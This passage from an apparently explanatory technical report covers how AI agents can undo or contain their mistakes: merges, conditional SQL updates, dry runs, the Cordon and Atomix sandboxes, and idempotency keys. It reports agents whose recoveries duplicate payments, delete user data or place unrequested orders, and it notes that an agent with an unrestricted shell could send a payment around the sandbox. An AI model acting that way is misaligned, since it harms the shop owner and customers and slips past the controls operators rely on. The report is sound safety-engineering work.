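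| Setting | Original | After the agent | Now | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rounding | 1 cent | 1 euro | 1 euro | 1 cent | 1 euro | 1 cent |
| Delivery fee | €4.90 | €4.90 | €5.50 | €4.90 | €5.50 | €5.50 |
| Courier collection | 16:00 | 12:00 | 14:00 | 16:00 | 14:00 | A person decides |

Restoring the whole file fixes the rounding but loses the new fee. Restoring it only if it hasn't changed since the agent's edit leaves the wrong rounding in place, so the agent has to escalate. The merge fixes the rounding, keeps the fee and leaves only the collection time to be decided. If the mistake is a commit, the agent doesn't have to write its own merge, because Git's `revert` does essentially the same thing.

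Waghmare and Sufi tested these three methods on small text files. They made four versions of one test, combining plain or accented text with two kinds of line ending, and all four versions gave the same result in every cell.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
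| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

In a fourth scenario, the software couldn't save the original text and blocked the agent's edit. The experiment has 48 observations, but its four files differ only in their characters and line endings, so they amount to little more than one test per cell. It demonstrates how the methods work but doesn't estimate how often later edits overlap in a real office. The later edits also always came before the repair began. If a colleague saves the file between the agent's check and its write, even the cautious methods could erase the colleague's edit.

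A merge can also give a wrong result without reporting a conflict. If the colleague had seen the noon collection time and added "order before 11:00 for same-day delivery" elsewhere in the file, the two edits wouldn't overlap. The merge would bring back the 16:00 collection and keep a notice that only made sense at noon. Merging programs compare only the text, not the reasons for it, so the agent should tell the colleague about the repair even when the merge finds no conflict. Conversely, Git treats changes to neighbouring lines as a conflict even if they are unrelated, which takes someone a minute to resolve.

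### Undoing a commit, a table or a row

Waghmare and Sufi also tested the undo steps for several Git and database tools, using two versions of each scenario. Their registry classifies the Git commit tool as R1 (restorable) and documents a soft reset as its undo. In the ordinary case, the reset restored the branch, the staged files and the files on disk.

The soft reset failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. During a merge, Git keeps marker files that record which branch is coming in, and the reset restored everything except these files. The project then looks the same as before, but the next commit will be an ordinary one, with no record of the merge. A check that compares only file contents would miss the problem.

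The reset also went wrong when another contributor had committed after the agent. Because it went back only one commit, it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so someone could commit it again. When the software first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest, it did not reset, and the contributor's commit stayed on the branch. Reverting the agent's commit by its identifier should also avoid this problem, since the identifier doesn't change when somebody adds to the branch, but Waghmare and Sufi didn't test that.

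The database tests used SQLite, a small database program. Creating a table and then dropping (deleting) it restored the database's earlier logical state, except that SQLite left behind a harmless empty internal table if the dropped table had numbered its rows automatically. The repair was dangerous if someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, because dropping the table erased that row and the database afterwards matched its original state exactly. When the software checked for later rows first, it postponed the deletion.

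Changing existing rows is closest to the shop's price mistake. The database tool made each update final before it returned, so SQL's own `ROLLBACK` command, which cancels unfinished changes, had nothing to cancel. A conditional reverse update did work. Suppose the agent changed a lamp from 7 euros to 5. The repair is

`UPDATE prices SET price = 7 WHERE product = 'lamp' AND price = 5`

If somebody has since set the lamp's price to 8 euros, the condition fails and the command changes no rows, so the price stays at 8 euros. Waghmare and Sufi's version restored the agent's row when nobody else had written anything or when someone had edited a different row. It changed nothing when someone had edited the same row.

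In the shop, this approach is much better than restoring the whole table. If the owner has already corrected 4 of the 360 wrong prices by hand, the agent resets 356 and sends the owner a list of the other 4. The database also checks and changes each price in a single command, so nobody else's edit can happen between the two steps, as it could with most ways of checking a file.

The condition compares only values, so it can't detect a decision to leave the price alone. If the owner looked at the lamp, decided that 5 euros was a good price and left it, the repair will change the price back to 7, and the owner will find out only from the agent's report. A version number that rises with every write would detect that the owner had typed 5 again, but not that the owner had seen the price and accepted it.

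### Two conditions for a repair

A repair has to remove the mistake and preserve later changes. Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking these separately, because the repair in the dropped-table case removed the mistake but lost the later changes. Comparing each restored row with the saved copy is a good check when nobody else is changing the data. If others have made later changes, a repair passes this check by erasing them, so the agent is very unlikely to notice the loss.

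Overwriting later changes can take longer to fix than asking first would have taken, as the earlier example of the owner's morning prices showed. A merge or a conditional update avoids most of that loss. If neither is available, the agent should save the current state before rolling back and report what each copy contains.

When repairing a mistake would conflict with a later change, a person should decide, preferably the one who made the later change. The agent can't tell from the saved copies which version is right. In the configuration file, 16:00 is the old collection time and 14:00 is the time a colleague chose while looking at a wrong one, and either could be right. The agent can usually repair everything else first and ask only about the conflict. If the settings depend on one another, it should wait to repair any of them, since restoring only some could leave the shop's programs with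 a combination that nobody has ever used.

### Versioned databases

Most databases keep only the current value of each row, so the agent or its software has to save old prices itself. Some databases can do this automatically with system-versioned tables, a feature of the SQL standard that stores each old row with the period during which it was valid. A query can retrieve the prices as they stood at 9:15 this morning, which lets the agent recover all 400 even if it expected to change only 40.

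Dolt, an open-source database, applies Git's model to tables, with commits, branches, merges and reverts. It compares rows and columns, whereas Git compares lines of text. If the agent changed a lamp's price and a colleague corrected its description, reverting the agent's commit keeps the new description. If both changed the price to different values, Dolt treats that as a conflict. Other services, such as Neon for PostgreSQL, use copy-on-write to branch a whole database quickly. A branch from before the mistake lets someone look up the old prices while the shop keeps running, but the shop has to write its own merge to restore them.

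## Dry runs and transactional sandboxes

The repairs described so far begin after a wrong change has taken effect, but an agent can also examine a change before it becomes final. In a *dry run*, a command reports what it would change without changing it. A *transactional sandbox* is an isolated workspace that holds back an agent's changes until a program or a person accepts or discards them. Both can stop a wrong e-mail or payment before it goes out, which a snapshot can't.

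### Inside a dry run

HashiCorp's Terraform is a program that sets up servers and databases to match a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of the servers and databases, compares it with the description, and lists the actions that would make the two match. Nothing changes until someone runs the separate apply command, which by default draws up a new plan and asks for approval. An agent can carry out exactly the list that a person approved by saving the plan to a file and applying that file.

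In Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, the server handles a dry-run request almost as if it were real. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes how the server fills in missing values, checks the request and returns the finished object without storing it. Some of the checks are add-on programs that might change something as they run, so the server rejects a dry run unless every one of them is declared to have no side effects in that mode. Built-in checks can have side effects too. Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-576*, gives the example of the quota check, which updates the remaining allowance with each request, so a careless preview could use up allowance for an object that was never created.

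Some delete commands have a preview too. `git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track, and with the option `-n` it only lists them. In the Cursor case described earlier, the list would probably have shown the policy files that were never in Git. The preview needs the same options as the real command. `git clean -n` skips the contents of untracked folders, so an agent that plans to run `git clean -fd` should preview it with `git clean -nd`.

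In a database, an agent can make the change and look at it before it becomes final. Suppose the shop's agent writes its price correction like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE prices SET price = ROUND(price * 0.7)
  WHERE status LIKE 'disc%';
-- the database replies: 400 rows updated
ROLLBACK;
```

An agent can test a database update inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Suppose it needs to change the prices of 40 discontinued products. It opens a transaction with `BEGIN` and runs the update. The agent now sees the new prices, but customers still see the old ones. The database reports 400 changed rows instead of 40, because the filter matches "discounted" products as well as "discontinued" ones, so the agent cancels the update with `ROLLBACK`. If the number had been right, the agent would have made the change final with `COMMIT`. Because the database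 carries out the update, this test also reveals errors that a list of the affected rows would miss, such as a price below the permitted minimum.

The method needs a tool that keeps the transaction open between calls, which the database tool in Waghmare and Sufi's tests didn't do. An open transaction also usually stops other people from editing the affected rows, so it suits a check that takes seconds, not one that has to wait until the owner is available. `ROLLBACK` undoes only changes to the database. If a price change adds an e-mail to a queue stored in the same database, `ROLLBACK` removes it from the queue, but if the change makes a program contact the mail server directly, `ROLLBACK` can't unsend the e-mail.

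### Rehearsing the repair

A repair is another set of changes, so the agent can preview it in the same way. After the shop's mistake, the agent can open a transaction, run the conditional updates that restore 360 old prices, and read the result. If some rows don't match, the agent knows before committing that someone has edited those prices since then.

Terraform can also check a repair afterwards. With the option `-detailed-exitcode`, the plan command returns 0 if there is nothing left to change, 2 if there is, and 1 if the command failed. A program can read that code instead of relying on the agent's judgment of its own work. However, a 0 shows only that the servers match the description, so this check won't catch a mistake in the description itself.

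The earlier cost formula gives an idea of what a preview is worth. Suppose a preview exposes 90% of the repairs that would fail, the agent escalates those, and no undo exists. With the same numbers as before ($p = 0.9$, 30 minutes to ask, 5,000 minutes for a failed repair), the expected cost is

$$1 + 0.1 \times (0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 5{,}000) \approx 54 \text{ minutes}$$

which is the same as for an undo that works nine times in ten. An agent with both might get down to 9 minutes, well below the 30 that asking takes. But that assumes the agent later notices nine-tenths of the failures that it overlooked in the preview. An agent that misread the preview will probably misread the result too, and if it misses the same failures both times, the cost stays at about 54 minutes.

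### How a preview can mislead

The system may change between the preview and the real command. HashiCorp warns that other people's changes can make the final effect differ from an earlier plan, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. According to HashiCorp's *modes and options*, its hosted service discards a saved plan if another run changes Terraform's state before anyone confirms the plan. That state is Terraform's own record of the servers, so a manual edit to a server would probably not trigger the discard. The safest approach is to make the real command depend on what the preview showed, as the conditional price update does.

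Many commands, such as the Unix delete command `rm`, have no preview. An agent can first list the files that match the same pattern, but the listing and the delete are separate commands and may not match the same files. Most mail programs have no dry run either, although the agent can save a draft and check the recipients. It can test database changes on a copy of the database.

A preview may also simulate only part of what happens. According to its documentation, the server-side dry run in Knative, an add-on for Kubernetes, starts no programs and contacts no external systems. A request could therefore pass the dry run and fail as soon as the server tries to download the program it names. Terraform's `-refresh=false` option saves time by not checking the real servers, but HashiCorp cautions that the resulting plan may be incomplete or wrong. In the shop, a preview of the price update would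 list 400 rows but none of the e-mails they trigger.

Finally, a preview can be accurate even when the command has the wrong target. If the agent thinks it is connected to the test database but is connected to the live one, the preview correctly lists changes to live prices. If the filter picks the wrong 40 products, the count still looks reassuring. An agent may even see 400 rows instead of 40 and take that as confirmation that the command works. The remedy is to write down the expected result before running the preview, using a source other than the command, because a count taken with the same faulty filter would match the faulty update. In the shop, the expected result would be the name of the database and the owner's list of 40 product numbers, which a program can compare with the preview row by row.

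Agents should be careful about where they send a preview. HashiCorp notes that a saved Terraform plan stores sensitive values in readable form, even if Terraform hides them on the screen. An agent that attaches the plan to an approval request in a company chat could irreversibly disclose a password.

### The output-commit problem

A dry run covers one command. If the agent's next step depends on the result, the agent needs a sandbox where it can continue as though the change had happened. The sandbox software must control which effects get out until the work is either kept or discarded.

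Designers of fault-tolerant computers studied this problem in the 1980s. Their systems saved checkpoints and resumed from one after a crash. But a printer can't undo a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed out. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, uses these examples to explain the *output-commit problem*, citing Strom and Yemini (1985). Before a system releases output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later.

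*Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, the patent on Strom and Yemini's method, describes two programs, A and B, that exchange messages and may act on a message before writing it to a permanent log. In one example, A receives a message and, as a result, sends one to B, which then sends a line of text to a printer. A hasn't yet logged the message it received. If A crashed now, that message would be lost, and the printed line would depend on a message the system had no record of. The software therefore holds the line back until the logs contain every message it depends on. It can tell when they do because each message carries a list of the latest messages, across all the programs, that led to it.

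The patent allows an exception if the receiver can do the work provisionally, as some databases can. The software may then send the message early and later signal the receiver to keep or discard the result.

Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead of holding output back by how long a message waits before it leaves and how much the system slows down. Recovery can also send the same output twice. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020), which covers software that handles continuous flows of data, includes preventing such duplicates in the problem to be solved, because nobody can retract the extra copy.

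Strom and Yemini's rule protects against crashes, but to protect against an agent's mistakes, somebody or something must also check that the work is right. Without that check, the software could log the shop's 400 price changes, recover them after any crash, and so treat the refunds as ready to release even if the prices are wrong. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) includes the check in its definition of a transaction, which becomes final only if the agent's work satisfies the conditions of the task and preserves the rules that must always hold. Otherwise the software rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

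### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent works in a private shadow copy of the files, so suppose for now that the shop keeps its prices in a file.

1. **Prepare.** The software intercepts each tool call and attaches it to the task's transaction. The price edit goes into the shadow copy. If the agent reads the file again, it gets the new prices, while the web shop still reads the old ones. The refunds go into an *outbox*, a list of outward actions waiting for release. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results that it came from, whether the agent has permission, and an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service perform a repeated request only once.
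2. **Validate.** The software checks the price edit and the refunds together, against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules.
3. **Settle or abort.** If the checks pass, the software writes a list of everything that it is about to make final, copies the new prices into the real file and releases the refunds. If they fail, it throws the shadow copy away and cancels the refunds, and no customer sees anything.

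If the computer crashes during settlement, the software compares the list with the files when it restarts. If they still agree, it finishes the settlement, and if they don't, it rolls back. It doesn't repeat a refund unless it has evidence that the first attempt never completed. If a command was still running when the computer crashed, a person has to work out how far the command got.

Checking an agent's calls together can reveal problems that no single call shows. In Chen and colleagues' main example, an agent investigating a breakdown reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares to post the summary in a chat channel. Reading the logs and posting a summary are each reasonable on their own. Cordon tracks which results came from which, so it can follow the key from the logs to the message even if the agent has reworded the text along the way.

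The outbox would not stop the shop's price e-mails, because the shop's own software sends them. They would be delayed only until the transaction settled and the real prices changed, and then all 400 price changes would start triggering e-mails. The operator would have to account for these e-mails in the validation, for example by limiting how many prices can change at once.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a built-in risk such as a secret leaking into a message or a very large deletion. An unprotected agent took the risky action every time. Cordon stopped all 45, while existing types of defence, such as rules for single tool calls and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 before settlement, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

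The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage. Chen and colleagues imitated nine types of defence and tested each on only five of the 45 workflows. They didn't test several defences together, as a careful company would use them, and they designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon's rules cover. The bigger concern for the shop is that those rules cover secrets, sensitive files and mass deletions. Cordon would release a list of 360 wrong prices, which contains no secret, unless the operator had added a rule about prices. The operator could model that rule on the one for mass deletions. In one test, Cordon blocked a clean-up command because too many files were waiting for deletion, even though the command stayed inside its allowed folder.

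Cordon didn't seem to interfere with harmless work. The agent completed 90.0% of tasks on a customer-service benchmark with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It completed every task on a set of command-line problems either way. When every request for approval succeeded, the 45 risky workflows took 31.4 seconds on average instead of 25.6. The approvals followed a preset policy, so these times are of little use for estimating the wait for a busy owner.

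Chen and colleagues also compared how Cordon and Git discard changes, using 15 trials in which an agent had left a project in a bad state.

| Method | Median time to undo | Median number of leftover differences | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset`, then `git clean` | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

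The first two Git methods left behind files that Git didn't track. Adding `git clean` removed those files, but that method failed in the trials where the agent had changed a file's permissions, which ordinary Git commands didn't restore. Cordon can undo a step by discarding the shadow copy. It does more work beforehand, so the sequence of failed step, undo and check took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git, a difference few people would notice.

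### Atomix

Cordon holds every outward action until the end of the task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets some run immediately, depending on how well the software can undo them.

| Class | When the action runs | If the transaction aborts | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | At once | The software runs a compensating action | Booking a courier who accepts cancellations |
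| Bufferable | At settlement | The software discards it | Editing the configuration file |
| Gated irreversible | At settlement | The software discards it | Sending a refund or an e-mail |

The reversible class resembles the exception in Strom and Yemini's patent, since the outside service receives the request early and may later receive a cancellation. The agent needs a real answer from the courier to plan its next step, but it can usually continue without knowing that an e-mail has arrived.

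Atomix also deals with several agents working at the same time. Each piece of work gets a number, and later work gets higher numbers. For every resource $r$, such as the price table, the software keeps a marker $F(r)$. The program that coordinates the agents may move the marker up to $e$ only when all work on $r$ with a number below $e$ has either settled or aborted. If $e(T)$ is the highest number in transaction $T$, the transaction may settle only when

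$$F(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ has read or may change}$$

Suppose one agent is correcting lamp prices in transaction 7, and another has read those prices to calculate refunds in transaction 8.

1. The software notes the version of the price table that the agent read, and holds the refunds. The agent gets a reply saying that they are in a queue.
2. The coordinating program *seals* the transaction, declaring that no more calls belong to it. If a call arrives late, the software aborts the transaction.
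3. The transaction waits until number 7 has settled or aborted.
4. The software checks whether the price table has changed since the agent read it. If number 7 changed it, the refunds rest on old prices, so the software aborts the transaction and schedules another attempt with the new prices.
5. If the operator has supplied a check of the content, the software runs it.
6. The software releases the refunds one after another.

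The fifth step is an optional check, and catching the shop's mistake depends on it. Atomix checks the order of the work but leaves the operator to check whether the work is correct. In a test with 22 invalid actions, it let all 22 through without such a check and none with one. A suitable check for the shop would compare the product numbers with the owner's list.

The shop's price update is hard to classify. Mohammadi and colleagues count database writes as reversible, so the 400 wrong prices would go live immediately, and customers could see them before the software reversed them. If the operator labeled the update bufferable instead, the database wouldn't run the command until settlement, and the agent would get a "queued" reply instead of the "400 rows updated" that alerted it to its error. Running the update first as a preview, inside an open database transaction, would give the agent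 the count without showing the prices to anyone.

#### What the tests found

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues made random tool calls fail while GPT-4.1 worked on 30 simulated customer-service tasks. In some of these failures, the tool completed its action but the reply was lost, which could lead the agent to repeat the action. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or half-finished changes.

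| Share of tool calls that failed | Atomix | Return to a checkpoint and repeat the calls | Six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 63% | 23–40% |
| 30% | 57% | 53% | 0–7% |

Atomix and the checkpoint method performed about equally at the higher failure rate, succeeding on 17 and 16 tasks respectively. They were also close in a larger comparison of 114 runs at the lower rate, where Atomix succeeded 59% of the time and the checkpoint method 54%. If failed calls were the only worry, an operator might well choose the checkpoint method because it is simpler.

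The two methods differ when an action is irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which an agent prepared an e-mail, but the work behind it then had to be abandoned because a tool failed, a better plan replaced it, the agent's information had gone out of date, a check rejected the work, or time ran out.

| Method | Wrong e-mails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
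| Compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat the calls | 200 |
| Reserve first, confirm later | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback, with a rule for e-mail | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with e-mail in the wrong class | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid e-mails. Zero errors in 500 attempts is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. Two older methods did as well as Atomix because the researchers had written code for the e-mail tool in each. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix takes less work, at about 17 lines of code per tool compared with 50 and 30, but this is more a matter of convenience than safety. The checkpoint method repeated calls that had already sent an e-mail. In a further simulation that combined failures, competing agents and irreversible confirmations, the checkpoint method finished 25% of runs cleanly at the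 higher failure rate, compared with 65% for Atomix and 62% or 63% for three other methods.

### Trying several repairs at once

A sandbox also lets an agent try more than one repair. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, a file system for this. It freezes the original folder and gives each attempt its own copy-on-write branch. The first attempt to succeed replaces the original, and the software invalidates the others. An agent could try three ways of fixing the shop's configuration file, test each one and keep the first that passes.

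Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Making changes final took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte.

Freezing the original prevents the merge conflicts described in the previous section, since nobody can edit the file while the attempts are running, but the colleague who wants to raise the delivery fee has to wait. If the agent keeps the first attempt that passes, the quality of the test is very important. Suppose each attempt has an even chance of being right, and the test passes every right repair and one wrong repair in ten. A single attempt then gives a right repair 50% of the time, a wrong one that passes 5% of the time, and a failure that goes to the owner 45% of the time. With three independent attempts, these figures are 83%, 8% and 9%, so the agent bothers the owner much less but makes more undetected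 mistakes. If an undetected mistake takes 5,000 minutes to sort out, three attempts take more time on average than one, about 415 minutes compared with 265. Asking the owner at once would take far less time than either. A better test helps more than extra attempts do. Wang and Zheng's software can also run every attempt and keep the one with the highest score, but the result depends on how good the scoring is.

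BranchFS can't undo anything an attempt does over the network. If each of the three attempts e-mails the courier company, the company gets three e-mails, even though BranchFS invalidates two of the three branches. Wang and Zheng suggest adding an outbox like Cordon's. They also propose a new operating-system function that would reliably stop the losing attempts' programs, but they haven't built it yet.

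### What a sandbox depends on

Every tool has to go through the sandbox. Cordon blocks calls it can't interpret or records that they have escaped its control. If the agent can open a shell with unrestricted network access and contact the payment service from there, the payment bypasses the outbox. Operators therefore have to close other routes around the sandbox, including the one an agent has when it holds its own payment password.

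Somebody also has to describe each tool correctly. Atomix sent 300 of the 500 wrong e-mails when its e-mail tool was labeled with the wrong reversibility class. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested descriptions that named the wrong resources. Naming too many only made agents wait longer than necessary, but naming too few let conflicting changes through 66 times in 200 trials. As with the reversibility classes, an operator who is unsure should choose the more restrictive label.

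Even with a correct description, Atomix can't make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it releases ten refunds and the payment service breaks down after the fourth, only four customers have their money. Atomix retries a few times, then stops and records which refunds went out. Preventing such partial results would require cooperation from the payment service.

Holding actions back also delays useful work. If correcting the shop's prices takes three hours and the whole task is one transaction, the first customer waits three hours for a refund that was ready in five minutes. The longer the transaction stays open, the more likely someone else is to change the prices. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend one transaction for each phase of work instead of one for the whole task. The shop could commit corrections for ten products at a time, but if the agent realizes during the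 third batch that its method is wrong, the changes to 20 products are already live. In a negotiation, the agent can't hold back its offer until the task is finished, because the task can't finish without the offer.

Until settlement, the agent can repair its own work as many times as necessary. Discarding a bad attempt is quick and nearly certain to succeed, so $r$ in the cost formula depends almost entirely on whether anyone notices the problem. The agent doesn't need to tell the owner about each discarded attempt, since nothing outside the sandbox has changed.

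The best time to involve a person is just before settlement, when the owner can read one summary, such as "you asked for 40 products; 400 price changes and 212 refunds are waiting", and easily spot the mistake. If the owner approved each call separately, the mistake would be hidden among hundreds of ordinary-looking refunds. To reduce the number of summaries, a program can settle routine cases that match the instructions exactly and send the owner only the rest.

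All three systems are research prototypes, so it is hard to say how much a company would gain from using them daily. Atomix is about 2,000 lines of Python that run in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues chose failure rates to stress the software, not to match those seen in practice. They leave a multi-machine version to future work. Open database transactions and Terraform plans are much older and already in everyday use, so they are the obvious place to start for an operator who wants protection now.

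## Retries and compensating actions in outside services

A sandbox can't hold back a call that an agent sends straight to an outside service such as a payment company, and each call takes effect separately. Suppose the shop owes a customer a 2-euro refund, this time a legitimate one, and the agent writes a short program that records a credit note in the accounts, pays the customer and e-mails a confirmation. The e-mail call fails because the agent misspelled a field name. The credit note and the payment have already taken effect, but the agent sees only an error message. If it corrects the spelling and reruns the whole program, it pays the customer another 2 euros and records a second credit note.

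Programmers call this *partial execution*. A database avoids it by grouping changes into one transaction, but the shop's accounts, the payment company and the mail server don't share a transaction.

The right response depends on the error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) say that an agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call when the error identifies a wrong value, and stop and tell the user when permission is refused. The misspelled field needs a correction, but only in the e-mail call. An agent that reruns the whole program also repeats the calls that worked.

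### How often rewritten code does harm

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how often such recoveries go wrong when the failure comes from the agent's own code rather than a fault injected by researchers. It uses recorded runs from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday applications that Pakhomov and colleagues also used. In 13,988 runs, 1,897 blocks of code failed after at least one call that changes data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the same changes again.

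Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so counting repeats doesn't measure harm. Trofimov and Novikov drew 200 cases at random, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones, and replayed each from its recorded code. They saved the databases before the failed block, just after it, and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two copies confirmed that the block had changed something in 145 cases. They then checked the changes made between the block's failure and the end of the run against what the task allowed. Two language models labeled every case separately and agreed about harm in 169 of the 200. One of the researchers reviewed the disputed cases and all those labeled harmful.

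The researchers could determine the outcome in 143 of the 145 confirmed cases, and the agent's recovery did harm in 30 of those 143. Older models are more common among the recorded failures than in the sample. Weighting for this gives an estimated harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

| Kind of harm | Harmful recoveries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 20 | The agent saved copies of the same address under new names |
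| Destruction | 4 | The agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run |
| Wrong change | 6 | The agent ordered a product that nobody had asked for |

Agents almost never repair the damage from a harmful recovery. Trofimov and Novikov found 51 harmful recoveries, and in 49 of the 51 the damage remained when the run ended. These counts include cases where the saved copies weren't enough to confirm the partial execution.

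We can apply the earlier cost formula to these figures, using 24.6% as the chance that a repair fails and 2 in 51 as the chance that the agent notices and undoes the failure. If an attempt takes 1 minute and asking takes 30, repairing takes less time than asking only if a harmful recovery takes under about two hours to sort out.

Current models may do better. Only 9 of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026, and 77 of the 143 came from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Its recoveries did harm 14% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B combined. But it ran in a single set-up, so the difference may not be due to the model. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved one shopping application. Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that some of the wrong orders may be ordinary planning errors that the agent would have made without any failure.

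### When no reply arrives

After an ordinary error in its code, an agent can look up which calls worked. A timeout is harder to handle because it shows only that no reply arrived in time. If the agent requested a refund, the service may never have received the request, may have paid the refund but failed to get its reply through, or may still have the request in a queue.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services for billing, e-mail, support tickets and similar work. Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once. The test software injected faults and kept its own record of what each service had done. The table gives the results for the six strongest models.

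| What really happened | Runs in which the action took effect more than once |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned an error message | 8% |
| The request was still waiting and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models usually looked up the result before retrying. This works if the action has already taken effect and shows up in the lookup. If the request is still pending, the lookup returns nothing and the agent sends a duplicate request.

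Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this by itself. Suppose a refund request times out. If the service never received it, the customer gets the money only if the agent sends another request, which it does within some time $T$. Now suppose instead that the service has the request and will pay after a delay $\delta$, and that a payment takes a time $\lambda$ to appear in the list of payments. If

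$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then the list looks the same in both cases until the agent sends its second request. An agent that always finishes the job in the case of the lost request must therefore pay twice in the case of the delayed one. It could avoid this by never sending again, but then some customers would get nothing.

Waiting before checking helps if somebody knows the longest possible delay. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs, compared with 39% when agents used their own judgment. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes instead of 3.

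Checking whether a call took effect is still much better than retrying blindly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds a check to the software around each tool. After an unclear result, the software repeats the call only if the check finds that the intended effect is absent, and not if the evidence is inconclusive. The paper tests this with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% on one task and 76% on the other to 20% on both.

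That comparison overstates the benefit of the check, because Mansoor and colleagues had told the other agent to retry without checking. A separate test shows more clearly what helped. The agent completed about 58% of tasks when it retried without checking, 72% when it checked and then retried if needed, and 80% when it checked but never retried. The last two figures are too close to rank with confidence, but most of the gain clearly came from checking.

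A check can also make an agent overconfident. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions whose outcomes they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually escalated to a simulated operator who knew what had happened. Li also tested software that checked before any repeat and told the agent it would do so. With GPT-6 Sol and delayed requests, escalations fell from 12% of runs to 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The software couldn't detect waiting requests any better than the model could.

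Some programs retry failed requests without involving the agent. When Li added this common feature, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Operators should therefore switch off automatic retries for any tool that pays, sends or creates something, unless the service can recognize a repeated request.

### Idempotency keys

A service can recognize repeated requests if the sender attaches an idempotency key, an identifier for one intended action. For example, if an agent requests a 2-euro refund with the key `refund-order-5120` and retries with the same key, the service can tell that both requests are for the same refund.

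1. The payment service finds no record of the key. It stores the key, pays the refund and saves its reply.
2. The reply gets lost, so the agent sends the same request with the same key.
3. The service finds the key and returns the saved reply without paying again.

An idempotency key also prevents a duplicate when the original request is still pending and a check would miss it, because the service treats the retry and the original as one request. However, the service has to support keys, may keep them for only a day or so, and will normally reject a known key that arrives with a different amount.

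In Li's original set-up, only billing and one social media service accepted keys. When Li changed every service to accept them, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%, because agents attached a key in 98% of runs without extra prompting. None of the 432 repeats of a delayed request that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from 68% of the 56 repeats where the first attempt had no key, and from both repeats where the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

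Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn this into a rule. Let $W$ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent can see. Then

$$\text{retry justified} \iff \text{same request and valid key} \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\ \text{the first attempt ended without effect in } w$$

An empty list of payments doesn't satisfy the second condition if a request may still be waiting to be processed. Under this rule, an unprotected retry is a mistake even if it causes no duplicate, because the agent couldn't have known it was safe.

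Models don't always reuse the right key after a timeout. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a single decision after a simulated timeout, with the original key in plain view. In some trials they also showed a useless key, varying only its label. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in all 40 decisions when it saw no other key, and in 39 of 40 when the useless one was labeled "Alternative key string". When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40, used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered four small software tasks, so it can't show how often this happens in practice, but agents could easily come across unrelated keys in logs and search results.

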